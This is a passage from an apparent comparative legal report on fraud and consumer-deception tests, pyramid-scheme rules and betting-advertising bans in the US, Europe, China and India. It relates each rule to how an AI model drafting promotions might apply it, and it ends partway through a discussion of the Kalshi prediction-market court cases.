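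The FTC also judges the overall impression rather than each sentence separately. A true explanation in the text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. An objective claim also usually implies that the advertiser has some basis for it, so a claim without one is deceptive even if nobody has shown it to be false. This last point is important for AI models, which can produce a plausible figure with no basis.

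The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 works in a similar way. A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though each fact is correct. In either case, the practice must also be likely to lead that consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Leaving out material information the average consumer needs can also be misleading. Authorities can prohibit such practices without proving intent, negligence or actual loss. A 2024 amendment on environmental claims did not change this general test. England has kept much the same rule since leaving the EU. It is now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose provisions on unfair practices took effect in April 2025.

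The table shows what each law requires for a completed violation. "No" in the last three rows means the authorities don't have to prove that element, though proving it may still help their case.

| | US mail and wire fraud | FTC deception test | England: Fraud Act | Germany: section 263 | France: article 313-1 | China: article 266 | India: section 318 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
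| False statement | Yes, as part of a scheme | Anything likely to mislead | Untrue or misleading | False or distorted facts | Yes, but a bare lie is generally not enough | Invented facts, as courts read it | Any deception | False, or likely to deceive overall |
| Silence | Half-truths count; pure silence usually needs a duty to speak | Counts if it misleads | Counts if there is a legal duty to disclose | Counts if there is a duty to speak | Generally not enough | Concealing the truth counts | Dishonest concealment counts | Counts if the information is material |
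| Knowledge or intent | Intent to defraud | Not required | Dishonesty, awareness that the statement may mislead, and intent to gain or cause loss | Intent, and an aim of unlawful gain | Intent to deceive | Intent, and an aim of taking property unlawfully | Fraudulent or dishonest intent, or intentional inducement | Not required |
| Materiality | Required | Required | Not a separate element | Not separate; the lie must cause the mistake | Not separate; the deception must lead to the handover | Not separate | Not separate; the deception must lead to the act | Must be likely to change a decision |
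| Victim's mistake | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as courts read it | Yes | No |
| Reliance | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as courts read it | Yes | No |
| Loss | No | No | No | Yes | "Detriment", often read broadly | A minimum amount | Not if property changes hands; otherwise actual or likely harm | No |

### What happens to the fund seller

In England, the seller has probably committed fraud as soon as they make the 12% claim, because its purpose was to earn the price or a commission. This would be true even if the buyer had looked up the real figure and walked away. Whether the units were worth the money does not affect this part of the offence, though it might affect the sentence.

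The American answer is similar, assuming that the seller used the phone or the internet so that the federal statute applies. Before May 2025, the answer could have depended on the city, because the federal appeals court covering Chicago upheld fraud convictions without an intended loss and the one covering New York did not. The Supreme Court ended that split in *Kousisis* but left open how important the lie has to be. The defendants favoured the traditional test, under which a statement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it (or if the speaker knew that this listener would). The government proposed a narrower test, under which the lie must go to the essence of the bargain. Justice Thomas, writing separately, doubted that the painters' lie was material, because the contracts were for repairing bridges. The fund seller might similarly argue that the buyer wanted units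 in this fund and got them. That argument looks weak, since investors buy funds for their returns, but the court has not ruled it out.

In Germany, the ordinary fraud charge probably fails because the buyer's total wealth is the same as before, even though the seller's deception led the buyer to pay. The result would be different if the units were worth less than their price, or perhaps if the investment were useless for the buyer's purpose.

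However, ordinary fraud is only one of several German fraud offences. Lewik, a glossary of legal terms, separately lists capital investment fraud, under section 264a of the Criminal Code. This offence covers false favourable statements about important facts in prospectuses and similar presentations of certain investments, made to a larger number of people. It does not require that anyone believed the statement or lost money. A seller who makes the 12% claim to one client in person may therefore escape liability, while one who prints it in a brochure probably would not. A social media post written by an AI model would be closer to the brochure.

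In France, the lack of any staging would be a bigger problem for the prosecution than the equal value. A court would generally not find *escroquerie* if the seller only states the figure, but it probably would if the seller also shows the buyer a forged performance report. A genuine financial adviser who exploits that status to make the lie credible could also be guilty. So a model that fulfills a request to "make a professional-looking fact sheet showing 12%" could supply the staging that turns a lie into fraud under French law. Even without staging, the lie is illegal, because French consumer law makes misleading commercial practices a separate crime.

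An Indian prosecutor could argue that the seller dishonestly induced the buyer to hand over money, and would not need to show a loss. The outcome in China is less certain, because a court might doubt that a seller who gave full value meant to take the buyer's money unlawfully. The rules on false advertising or securities would then fit better than article 266.

The results change much more if the seller honestly copied the 12% figure from the fund manager's website. Every criminal charge becomes hard to prove, except possibly in England if the seller suspected the figure might be wrong. But the claim is just as likely to mislead a reasonable buyer, so it is still deceptive under both the FTC's test and the European one. In the United States, though, a securities regulator would be more likely than the FTC to pursue a case about a fund.

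### The shared core

The criminal laws in the table all involve the deliberate use of deception to get money or property. Most also require that the false statement could have affected the victim's decision, or that it actually did. A reasonable definition of the shared core is therefore a knowingly false or misleading claim, about something that matters to the recipient's decision, made to obtain money or property. This is a little wider than French criminal fraud, which also requires a supporting manoeuvre or abuse of status. It is narrower than the consumer rules, which don't require knowledge that the claim is false or misleading.

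Outside the shared core, laws differ on whether a lie alone is enough, whether silence counts when there is no duty to speak, whether the deception has to succeed, and whether a person who receives fair value has been wronged. The difference over fair value seems to reflect different ideas of what fraud law protects. German law protects people's wealth, so the court calculates whether the deception left the victim poorer. American courts have accepted that losing property through deception is an injury in itself, even if the victim receives something of equal value in return. English criminal law focuses on the dishonest conduct.

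These differences matter less for a model than they may seem to from the table. No country discussed here treats knowingly making the false 12% claim as acceptable sales practice. They disagree mostly about which offence it is and how severely to punish it. A model asked to write the claim can therefore decline and offer to write "4%" instead without looking up any country's law. The choice of definition matters for harder requests, where the seller may be honestly wrong or wants to leave something out. Permission rules, such as bans on pyramid schemes, still depend on the country. The shared core may or may not make a good rule for AI companies, because a definition that most countries accept may still leave out conduct that many of them forbid.

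### US law is several definitions

An AI company that decided to follow American law on fraud would still have to choose which American law to follow. The fund buyer could not ordinarily sue for deceit, because that claim requires economic loss, but many American courts would let the buyer cancel the purchase without showing any loss. Private investors who sue for securities fraud also have to prove a loss, while the federal securities regulator does not. Each state also has its own law. In New York, civil fraud requires the victim's reliance to be reasonable, so a buyer who ignored obvious warning signs might lose.

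In *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit had to consider how much these definitions have in common. The case concerned advertisements for TurboTax, a tax program whose free edition was only for people with "simple tax returns", which most American taxpayers don't have. The FTC's administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency, concluded that the advertisements were likely to mislead a significant minority of consumers, and the FTC ordered Intuit to follow strict conditions whenever it called a product free.

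The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order because the FTC should have brought the case in an ordinary federal court. It accepted that the FTC does not have to prove damage or fraudulent intent. But it found that fraud, deceit and deceptive advertising "share a common core", a false material representation, and that this was enough to require that a court hear the claim. The decision did not make the FTC's test a test for fraud. Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, adds that the ruling covers only deceptive advertising and binds only within the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi).

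If a company used the wire fraud definition, its model could help a seller repeat a wrong figure as long as the seller seemed honest. Under the FTC's test, the model would ask for a basis for the figure and also check for omissions. The FTC's test seems better suited to drafting, since a model can read the words but usually can't tell what the user intends. It is less suitable for deciding whether to ban a customer for fraud. Wire fraud carries a sentence of up to 20 years, while a deceptive advertisement can be an honest mistake, so calling both fraud would be unfair to careless sellers.

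The company would also have to keep the definition up to date. A model that learned the definition of wire fraud from older New York cases could well treat the fund buyer's fair deal as a defence.

### How gullible is a reasonable consumer?

The American and European consumer tests both depend on how an imagined consumer would understand a claim, so the result can vary with where that consumer lives. In a 1963 decision quoted in its policy statement, the FTC observed that a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that a seller isn't liable for every foolish misunderstanding. This is sensible in the United States, where people know the name, but shoppers in a country where nobody had heard of Danish pastry might reasonably think it came from Denmark.

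The FTC may require surveys or other evidence of how buyers understand an implied claim. For example, it dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft products on sale in Alaska because its staff had not shown that customers believed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. A model rarely has a survey of the user's audience, so it is likely to rely on whatever its training data suggests about ordinary consumers, and much of that data may be American.

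European law openly allows for local differences. The directive describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, taking account of social, cultural and linguistic factors. National courts apply this test using their own judgment rather than statistics. In 2000, before the directive existed, the European Court of Justice considered a skin cream whose name included the word "lifting". It thought the average consumer ought not to expect the cream's effects to last like those of a surgical facelift, but it left the German court to check whether Germans understood the word differently from other Europeans.

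What people understand is partly a question of fact, but legal systems have made different value judgments about how careful people ought to be. In a 1995 case about Mars ice cream bars, the European Court of Justice held that reasonably circumspect shoppers know that a "+10%" band covering more than a tenth of the wrapper doesn't promise more than 10% extra. Canada's Supreme Court was more protective in *Richard v. Time Inc.* (2012), a Quebec case about a letter that announced in bold type that the recipient had won US$833,337 and gave the conditions in smaller print. A lower court had assumed a consumer of average intelligence and scepticism, but the Supreme Court held that Quebec's statute protects a "credulous and inexperienced" one.

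Standards also change within a country. According to the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, a "capacity to deceive" was enough for a practice to count as deceptive in the United States before 1983, and an appeals court had described the law as protecting a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Critics of the test adopted in 1983 expected it to make deception harder to prove. Europe may be moving slightly the other way. In 2024, the Court of Justice accepted that courts can consider whether cognitive biases would affect the average consumer's decision, though it kept its basic description of that consumer.

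The reasonable consumer standard reflects local assumptions about gullibility, but they don't affect every claim equally. The 12% figure would mislead a careful investor in any country. Vaguer praise is harder to judge. The FTC generally doesn't act against obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but it objected when a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" because the surrounding claims made people more likely to believe it. Similarly, "a miracle fund" might be harmless in a joke between traders but misleading in a post to first-time investors.

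The FTC judges a message from its target group's point of view, which helps in such cases. The EU directive does something similar for groups that are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the seller could reasonably foresee the effect on them. A model therefore needs some idea of the audience even under a deception rule, and the readers' experience with investments may be more informative than their nationality. The model could instead write every post for the most trusting readers, which would protect more people but make a lot of ordinary advertising dull.

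## When does direct selling become an illegal pyramid scheme in different countries?

The United States, the European Union, China and India all forbid schemes that pay people mainly for recruiting. They differ on the commission an ordinary multi-level seller earns when recruits buy the company's products. American and European law generally allow that commission if the purchases reflect real demand. China forbids it. India permits direct selling but defines a pyramid scheme so broadly that the commission's legality is unclear. Anthropic bans pyramid schemes without defining them, so anyone applying the ban has to pick one of these tests.

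In one month, a small-scale seller at the supplement company from the recruiting example might sell $300 of products to customers and earn 20%, or $60. If ten recruits each buy $100 of products from the company, the seller also earns 10% of those purchases, or $100. Recruits' purchases would then account for $100 of the seller's $160, or 62.5%.

The 62.5% looks bad, but it would be the same whether the ten recruits resold the products or were left with them unsold. If they resold everything, all of the seller's income ultimately came from outside customers. Even if only $200 of their $1,000 in purchases reached customers, half of the seller's income ($60 plus $20) would come from retail sales.

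### The United States

The usual American test comes from the FTC's 1975 decision against Koscot, a cosmetics company whose new sellers had to buy large amounts of stock. The FTC's *Business Guidance Concerning Multi-Level Marketing* restates the test as whether participants pay the company for both the right to sell a product and the right to rewards for recruiting that are "unrelated to the sale of the product to ultimate users". Lawful multi-level companies often charge for the right to sell too, so disputes are usually about the rewards.

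The FTC objected that such rewards draw people into recruiting instead of selling, until there are too many sellers for the available customers. It also objected that the rewards depend on a promise that cannot come true for everyone, because the last people to join have nobody left to recruit. If every seller recruited ten more, the eighth generation would contain 100 million people and the tenth would need more people than are alive. Whenever the network stopped growing, about nine in ten members would be in the last generation, with no recruits.

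Real networks are less regular, and the FTC lost its best-known case about one. In 1979, it decided that Amway, which sold mostly soap and detergents, was not a pyramid scheme. The administrative law judge's decision, in the official report of the FTC (1979), explains that Amway's recruiters earned commission on product sales and not on recruitment itself. It also describes three safeguards:

1. Each seller had to sell to ten retail customers every month.
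2. Each seller had to certify having resold 70% of the products bought that month.
3. A recruiter had to buy back the stock of any recruit who left the business.

The FTC ruled in *In the Matter of Amway Corporation, Inc., et al* (1979) that Amway's pay structure was lawful but some of its income claims were not. The final order prohibited the company from fixing prices and from misrepresenting what new sellers were likely to earn.

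The safeguards had a weak point because they relied on sellers to vouch for their own sales. In September 2026, the FTC (2026) announced a new case against Amway and two affiliated training groups. Truth in Advertising's *FTC Takes Decisive Action Against Amway* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of the complaint, reports an allegation that Amway's own sellers had bought more than three-quarters of the products it sold in the United States in recent years. Mondaq's *Amway To Pay $225 Million Over Alleged False Earnings Claims* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that regulators also alleged the training groups told sellers to record their own purchases as customer sales.

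The proposed settlement would bring back the 70% figure with much stricter checks. ConsumerAffairs' *Amway agrees to $225 million settlement over sales and earnings claims* reports that sellers would have to sell at least 70% of each month's purchases to other people, Amway would have to send customers receipts, and independent auditors would review Amway's records. Recruiters would earn substantially less when their recruits buy products without reselling them. The settlement needed a federal judge's approval, and no court has found the allegations true. Amway rejects the regulators' description of its business and denies that its sales data is inaccurate.

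The hardest question in American law is how to treat products that members buy for themselves. BurnLounge, a music business that operated from 2005 to 2007, sold packages for $29.95 to $429.95 a year. Members who paid another $6.95 a month could earn cash, largely by selling packages to new members. In *Federal Trade Commission v. BurnLounge, Inc* (Christen, 2014), the appeals court held that this was a pyramid scheme. BurnLounge argued that members who used their packages were ultimate users, so rewards for selling to them were for product sales. The FTC argued that a sale to another member could never count as a sale to an ultimate user.

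The court rejected both arguments. Members can be ultimate users, and their purchases do not by themselves make a business a pyramid scheme. But the court also had to consider why members bought, and it had unusually good evidence that hardly anyone wanted the packages without the chance to earn money from them. Among people who joined the cash program, 67% had bought the most expensive package, compared with 17.3% of those outside it. When an injunction ended the cash rewards, monthly revenue fell from $476,516 to $10,880.

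Few cases include an experiment like this, and Christen did not decide how strong the link between rewards and real sales must be when the evidence is less clear. The Direct Selling Association, the industry's trade body, welcomed the decision because it accepted pay based on what sellers themselves consume. FTC staff have since emphasised the ruling's limits. They accept purchases that meet a seller's genuine personal demand, but treat purchases made to reach a rank or qualify for a bonus as a warning sign. Selling a real product is not a defence, and neither is promising to buy back unsold stock.

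The guidance also rejects any percentage-based test. Companies understandably find this frustrating. One law firm's critique of the revised guidance has a title ending in "more content, less clarity". *FTC Staff's Revised MLM Guidance* notes that the FTC has renounced a 2004 advisory letter in which it had told the industry that the amount of internal consumption did not determine whether a company was a pyramid scheme. In 2023, however, a federal court in Texas ruled that the FTC had not proved that the skincare company Neora was a pyramid scheme.

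### The European Union

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so authorities don't have to show that a particular consumer was likely to be misled. Entry 14 covers setting up, running or promoting a pyramid scheme. In such a scheme, a consumer gives something of value for the chance to receive compensation that comes mainly from introducing other consumers, not from selling or consuming products.

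The word "consumption" helps multi-level marketing companies. If recruits buy supplements because they want to take them, the commissions on those purchases come from consumption, even if no outsider buys any.

In *4finance* (2014), the Court of Justice set out three conditions for a pyramid scheme. The scheme must promise participants a chance to make money, the promise must depend on bringing in more people, and most of the money paid to participants must not come from real economic activity. The case concerned a Lithuanian lender that gave customers 20 litas (about €6) for each friend they introduced. Each friend paid a registration fee of 0.01 litas, less than one euro cent. The court held that a payment of any size can count, but that fees this small could not have funded the bonuses. Rewarding customers for introducing friends is therefore not enough to make an offer a pyramid scheme.

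In *Loterie Nationale* (2016), the court made this condition harder to avoid. The Belgian scheme Lucky 4 All recruited people to play the national lottery in groups, and its organisers argued that no new player's money went directly to existing players. The court held that an indirect financial link between new players' contributions and existing players' compensation can be enough. A company therefore can't escape the ban simply by passing recruits' money through lottery tickets, or presumably through products nobody wants.

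The European test is only a starting point for a post aimed at Spain or Germany, because both countries add rules of their own. Spain's retail trade law forbids multi-level companies from requiring new sellers to make a minimum purchase unless the company agrees to buy the goods back on the same terms. Germany makes it a separate crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to get consumers to buy by promising them rewards for persuading others to make the same kind of purchase.

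### China

China's State Council issued two regulations in 2005 that together rule out most multi-level selling. One of them, the Regulation on the Administration of Direct Selling, requires direct-selling companies to hold a licence. To qualify, a company must have at least 80 million yuan in registered capital and keep a deposit of at least 20 million yuan. It can pay sellers only for their own sales to consumers, and a seller's total pay cannot exceed 30% of those sales.

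China's Regulation on the Prohibition of Pyramid Selling bans paying people according to how many others they recruit, making them pay or buy goods to join, and paying them on the sales of the people below them. Multi-level companies elsewhere normally pay people in this last way. So a plan that American regulators might spend years investigating is illegal on its face in China, even if every product goes to a satisfied customer.

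The criminal law is narrower than the regulations. It applies to people who organise or lead a scheme, and guidance from 2013 sets the threshold at 30 participants and three levels. Under the same guidance, authorities should not treat pay based on a team's sales as a crime if the real purpose is to sell goods, but such pay remains an administrative violation. Someone who persuades others to join can be fined 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, while an ordinary participant can be fined at most 2,000.

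### India

India's Consumer Protection (Direct Selling) Rules of 2021 recognise selling through a network of sellers as a legitimate business. They also ban pyramid schemes, which they define as layered networks in which members enrol others to benefit from their enrolment, "action or performance". Read literally, this definition covers almost every multi-level pay plan, because buying products is an action and selling them is a performance. That would be odd in rules written to regulate direct selling. The more sensible reading is probably that the definition covers people who subscribe to a scheme, not people who sell goods, but the text does not make this distinction clear.

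The older law, the Prize Chits and Money Circulation Schemes (Banning) Act of 1978, is harsher. It prohibits schemes for making "quick or easy money" and schemes that take money in return for a promise of payment that depends on enrolling members. Running or joining such a scheme carries a maximum prison sentence of three years, and publishing an advertisement for one carries a maximum of two.

Indian authorities have acted against Amway, the company whose 1979 case became the American model for lawful multi-level selling. In 2007, the Andhra Pradesh High Court refused to stop a police investigation into Amway's Indian business because it thought the pay plan appeared to be a money circulation scheme. In 2022, India's Enforcement Directorate, which investigates financial crime, froze about 7.6 billion rupees (roughly $99 million) of Amway India's assets and accused it of fraud disguised as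 direct selling. That accusation was not a conviction, and Amway's plan had changed over the years.

### The $160 seller under each test

| Law | Result on the figures given | Facts still needed |
|---|---|---|
| US: Koscot test | Undecided | What sellers pay to join; why the recruits bought; whether sellers must recruit or meet purchase targets to qualify for pay |
| EU: blacklist | Probably lawful if recruits use or resell the products | Whether joining requires a payment; whether the money for commissions comes mainly from genuine product sales |
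| China: 2005 regulations | The $100 commission is unlawful | For a criminal case, the seller's role, the size and depth of the network, and whether its purpose is to sell goods |
| India: 2021 rules and 1978 act | Unclear, and unlawful on a literal reading | Whether the recruits are buying goods or a place in a scheme; whether pay depends on enrolling them |

In China, any pay based on a recruit's sales or purchases would break the rule, so the result doesn't depend on the 62.5%. The seller's total pay is also too high, since $160 is about 53% of the $300 in personal sales and the cap is 30%. The $60 commission alone would comply if the company had a licence.

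In the United States, this plan could be legal or illegal. It looks defensible if the recruits buy $100 a month because they like the supplements, or if they resell most of them. It looks much worse if they must spend $100 a month to stay eligible for bonuses. Some settlements impose a firmer standard than the general law. The FTC's settlement with Vemma, a nutrition company it sued in 2015, made sellers' pay depend on getting a majority of their revenue from real customers. That standard applied only to Vemma, but this seller would probably have failed it, because only $300 of the $1,300 in sales went straight to customers.

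A model could apply the Chinese rule using only a user's description of a pay plan, but it could not reliably apply the American one, which depends on how the business operates in practice. The evidence for that is in sales records that a regulator usually has to demand. A confident verdict on whether a company is a pyramid scheme under US law would mostly be a guess, unless a court had already decided.

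### What sellers earn

Evidence on earnings is much more consistent than the law. In its complaint against the health products company Forever Living, the FTC used the company's own data to show that in each of five years, at least 77% of the participants who bought, sold or recruited during the year received no compensation. After two full years, more than 89% of new participants had not received enough from the company to cover start-up costs of just over $300. Truth in Advertising reports that the Amway complaint put the median bonus for 2023 at $139 before expenses. Fewer than 1,600 of more than 241,000 Amway sellers, about 0.7%, received $40,000 or more.

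These figures come from complaints against companies that regulators chose to sue. The counts can also include people who joined only to buy at a discount. Forever Living's public income statements described the unpaid majority roughly this way, but the FTC alleged that the company had no basis for suggesting they weren't trying to earn money. Payments from the company may not include profit that sellers made by reselling products at a markup, but the figures also generally leave out what sellers spent on travel, training and stock.

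Companies' own disclosures avoid the problem of regulators picking the numbers. The health products company LifeWave stated that 79% of its active participants earned no commission in 2024, according to the FTC. FTC staff reviewed the income disclosures of 70 multi-level marketing companies for a 2024 report and found that most participants in most of the companies received $1,000 or less a year before expenses. But companies decide whom to count as "active", and leaving out people who earned nothing raises the average.

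In a survey the AARP Foundation published in 2018, 47% of people who had taken part in multi-level selling said they had lost money, 27% said they had broken even and 25% said they had made a profit. Those answers rely on memory, and few part-time sellers keep careful accounts. Christen cites the worst figure, the trial court's finding that 93.84% of BurnLounge's cash-earning members never recovered their investment. That finding rests on the company's records and a full trial, but BurnLounge was a pyramid scheme, so we can infer little from it about lawful companies.

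Based on these sources, the typical participant very likely earns little or nothing. Whether most lose money is less certain, partly because that depends on how much value they got from products they used themselves. Low earnings also don't prove that a business is a pyramid scheme. The administrative law judge in the original Amway case found that three-quarters of its distributors quit after the first year and still considered the plan lawful.

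The industry's defenders mostly argue about how much regulation this justifies. Gum (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, calls the FTC's concern about earnings claims legitimate but overbroad. She cites an economic analysis that criticizes the agency's case for new rules, partly because that case assumed the FTC would otherwise stop bringing enforcement cases. This criticism of the cost-benefit calculation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that sellers earn more than the figures above suggest.

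### False income claims and forbidden pay plans

A false income claim is deceptive under all four legal systems, whether or not the company's pay plan is legal there. For example, if most sellers earn almost nothing, the line "anyone can do the same" in the recruiting post misleads people in California, Madrid, Shanghai and Mumbai.

American regulators have developed the most detailed rules for earnings claims. FTC staff say an earnings claim should reflect what a typical person in the audience is likely to achieve after expenses. A truthful post about an unusually good month is still misleading unless it also states, clearly and right beside the claim, what typical sellers earn and spend. A disclaimer such as "results not typical" is not enough. A company or seller without reliable data on typical results should make no earnings claims. This rules out the user's truthful variation, "my best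 month brought in $2,000", unless the company has the data and the user adds it to the post.

*Examining the FTC's Stance on Representations of Business Expenses* (Jovanovic and Warren) points out that the FTC's insistence that earnings be stated after expenses is guidance, not binding law, and that courts have not fully tested it. The ban on deceptive claims is not in doubt, and it applies to individual recruiters as well as companies. In April 2026, the FTC (2026) announced a case against Stormy Wellington, a senior participant in two multi-level companies, over false or baseless income claims. It also settled with a couple who recruited for LifeWave. One of them had told a meeting that she couldn't wait to help people make "$25,000 or more a week". At most 0.035% of active participants made that much in 2024.

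The FTC's January 2025 proposal, *Deceptive or Unfair Earnings Claims; Earnings Claim Rule Regarding Multi-Level Marketing*, would prohibit misleading or unsubstantiated earnings claims in multi-level marketing, but the agency has not adopted it. Such claims are already illegal, as the FTC acknowledged, so the rule would mainly let the agency seek civil penalties and refunds, which became harder to get after a 2021 Supreme Court decision. Kelley Drye's *FTC Puts Pedal to the Metal to Release Proposed Rule*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the proposal would not prescribe particular disclosures, though the FTC asked separately for comments on adding stricter requirements.

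The two Republican commissioners at the time voted against the proposal, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman later that month. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 still lists it among current rulemakings, with a warning that a listing implies no final decision. A model would therefore be wrong to describe it as existing law.

Even an honest post can break the law in China. Only a licensed company and its branches may recruit direct sellers there, so the user could not lawfully publish an invitation to join. The company could recruit but could not advertise what its sellers earn, even if the figures were accurate and included every seller who earned nothing. American regulators want income claims to appear with typical earnings and expenses, but adding these in China would put more prohibited information in the advertisement.

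## Why are betting, investment and health promotions lawful in some countries and banned in others?

Most bans on these promotions apply even when the promotion is truthful. A bookmaker needs a licence to advertise in Britain, a private bookmaker can't get one in mainland China, and India now forbids everyone to advertise online games played for money. Investment rules also differ mostly over who may sell a product and to whom. Health claims are the main exception. The European Union, the United States and India all object to unproven claims, but they disagree about what counts as proof and who has to check it.

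We can quickly identify the basis for a ban by asking what the promoter would have to change to make the promotion lawful. If different wording would be enough, the ban is based on falsity. If the same words would be lawful coming from another company, it is based on the lack of a licence. If the promotion only needs a better study behind it, the ban is based on lack of proof. If no change would make it lawful, the country forbids the activity itself. An AI model that drafts promotions can change only the wording, and it usually has to rely on what the user says about everything else.

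### Betting

Suppose a bookmaker wants an advertisement that reads "Stake $10 on the home team and collect $25 if it wins". The bookmaker always pays winning bets, so the advertisement deceives nobody.

In the United States, sports betting is legal in some states and not in others. In 1992, Congress forbade most states to authorise or license it, without making the betting itself a federal crime. The U.S. Supreme Court struck that law down in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) because Congress had used it to restrict what state legislatures could legalise. Congress could regulate sports betting directly, Justice Alito wrote in a passage quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, but otherwise "each State is free to act on its own". Close to 40 states have since legalised it in some form. California and Utah have not, so a sports betting advertisement that is lawful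 in neighbouring Nevada is unlawful in both.

Britain's Gambling Act 2005 requires any company that offers betting to people in Great Britain to have a licence from the Gambling Commission, and makes it an offence to advertise unlawful gambling. Licensing aims to keep crime out of gambling, make it fair, and protect children and vulnerable people. A licensed bookmaker could run the $10 advertisement, but not with a famous Premier League footballer in it, because the advertising code forbids betting ads that appeal strongly to under-18s. That restriction doesn't rest on any of the four grounds. It applies even though the seller has a licence and the claim is true, because the footballer's picture might attract children.

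China's Criminal Law punishes people who run gambling businesses or organise gambling for profit, and the country's advertising law forbids ads with gambling content. Ordinary gamblers face fines or short detention. But the state runs lotteries, including one that takes predictions on football matches. The ban is therefore partly a state monopoly, and private bookmakers cannot get a licence.

India changed its rules most recently, with a law that Parliament passed in August 2025 and that took effect on May 1, 2026. *The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025* (India Code, 2025) forbids offering online money games or advertising them in any medium. It defines an online money game as one that a user plays by paying money or other stakes in the expectation of winning money or something else of value, whether the game depends on skill or chance.

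The unusually broad advertising ban applies to anyone who makes an advertisement, helps to make one or is "otherwise involved" in making one. The penalty clause is narrower and covers people who make an advertisement or cause someone to make it. They face up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 5 million rupees, or both. The Act seems to cover a human copywriter. It is less clear whether an AI company is "involved" when its model drafts the copy, and the Act does not mention AI.

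The definition clearly covers online rummy for money. It covers the $10 football bet less clearly, because the customer is betting on a game that other people play, but most Indian states already ban that kind of betting under older laws. The bigger change was for games of skill, which Indian courts had long treated as something other than gambling. Legal 500's *SC Dismisses Review Petitions Against Tamil Nadu And Karnataka Gaming Ban Judgments* (2026) describes a separate case in which India's Supreme Court held in May 2026 that this distinction does not protect betting on such games. The court refused to reconsider in October.

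The Indian government's reasons for its ban are mostly about harm. The Press Information Bureau's *A New Era of Online Gaming Governance* (2026), an official briefing, cites reports of addiction, financial losses, money laundering and suicides. It also says that gaming platforms often rely on misleading claims of easy gains, but the ban applies equally to platforms that make no such claims. The briefing estimates that these games have affected around 450 million people and caused losses of more than 200 billion rupees. If the estimate is right, the average loss is only about 440 rupees (roughly $5) each, so the serious harm must fall on a much smaller group. India chose a ban, but another country could respond to the same pattern with spending limits.

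The company behind the rummy site A23 has challenged the ban, according to Mint's *Gaming firm flags rise of illegal offshore operators before SC*. It asked the Supreme Court to decide whether Parliament can ban money games without distinguishing games of skill from games of chance, and the court listed the case for December 2. The company's lawyer said that illegal offshore operators were booming because legitimate ones had closed. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible.

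Google had run a pilot scheme that let fantasy sports and rummy apps into its Indian app store. ABP Live's *Google's Real-Money Gaming Case Ends* reports that the company stopped accepting ads for real-money games in January 2026, four months before the Act's ban took effect. OpenAI refuses gambling ads worldwide, so it avoids such country-by-country decisions.

### When one country calls the same bet two things

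American courts are considering whether trading contracts on the result of a football match legally counts as betting. Kalshi, a New York company, runs a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts on whether something will happen. A contract might pay $1 if the home team wins and nothing if it loses. At 40 cents each, $10 buys 25 contracts, which pay $25 if the team wins. To the customer, this is the same as a bet with a bookmaker, but a bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of the bet, while on an exchange other traders do.

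Whether Kalshi's sports contracts are bets or swaps, a type of derivative, could decide which law applies to them. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates derivatives, exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on a registered exchange, and Kalshi's exchange is registered with the CFTC. If the sports contracts are swaps, a state may be unable to apply its gambling laws to them. If they are bets, Kalshi needs a gambling licence in states that offer one and can't operate in states that don't.

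Kalshi began listing sports contracts in January 2025 by certifying to the CFTC that they complied with the law, which allowed it to sell them without advance approval. Its advertising made its position harder to defend. The Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states". Sports made up more than 90% of its trades in 2025 and 95% of its revenue. Law professor Vladeck notes in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that when the judges put a Kalshi screen next to a licensed bookmaker's for the same game, the two were nearly identical.

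Four federal appeals courts have ruled, all at an early stage of the cases.

| Court, 2026 | States | Are the sports contracts swaps? | Can the state apply its gambling law for now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, April | New Jersey | Yes | No |
| Ninth Circuit, August | Nevada | No | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit, September | Ohio and Tennessee | No | Yes, and it could even if they were swaps |
| Fourth Circuit, November | Maryland | One judge said yes, one said no and one left it open | Yes |

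The disagreement is largely about the words "associated with". The federal definition of a swap includes a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". In the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), the majority thought sports results easily meet this definition because they affect sponsors, advertisers, television networks and local communities. New Jersey and the dissenting judge warned that, on this reading, the CFTC could end up regulating even bingo and ping-pong. The majority called such examples far-fetched and noted that regulators can narrow the definition.

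The Sixth Circuit read the same words more strictly. National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Deepens Circuit Split* (2026) explains that the judges required an event inherently connected with money, such as a change in interest rates or a default on a debt, rather than one with only indirect financial effects. This seems the more sensible reading, since almost any event costs somebody money, but the word "inherent" isn't in the part of the statute the courts were interpreting. The Ninth Circuit added that a CFTC regulation already prohibits contracts relating to gaming. The Third Circuit had given that regulation little weight because the CFTC had chosen not to enforce it against sports contracts.

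The Maryland case shows how open the question still is. CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws* reports that three judges gave three different opinions. One left the question open but sided with Maryland because Congress had not clearly displaced the state's power over gambling. Kalshi lost, but its response that judges "can't agree with each other on why we're wrong" is fair.

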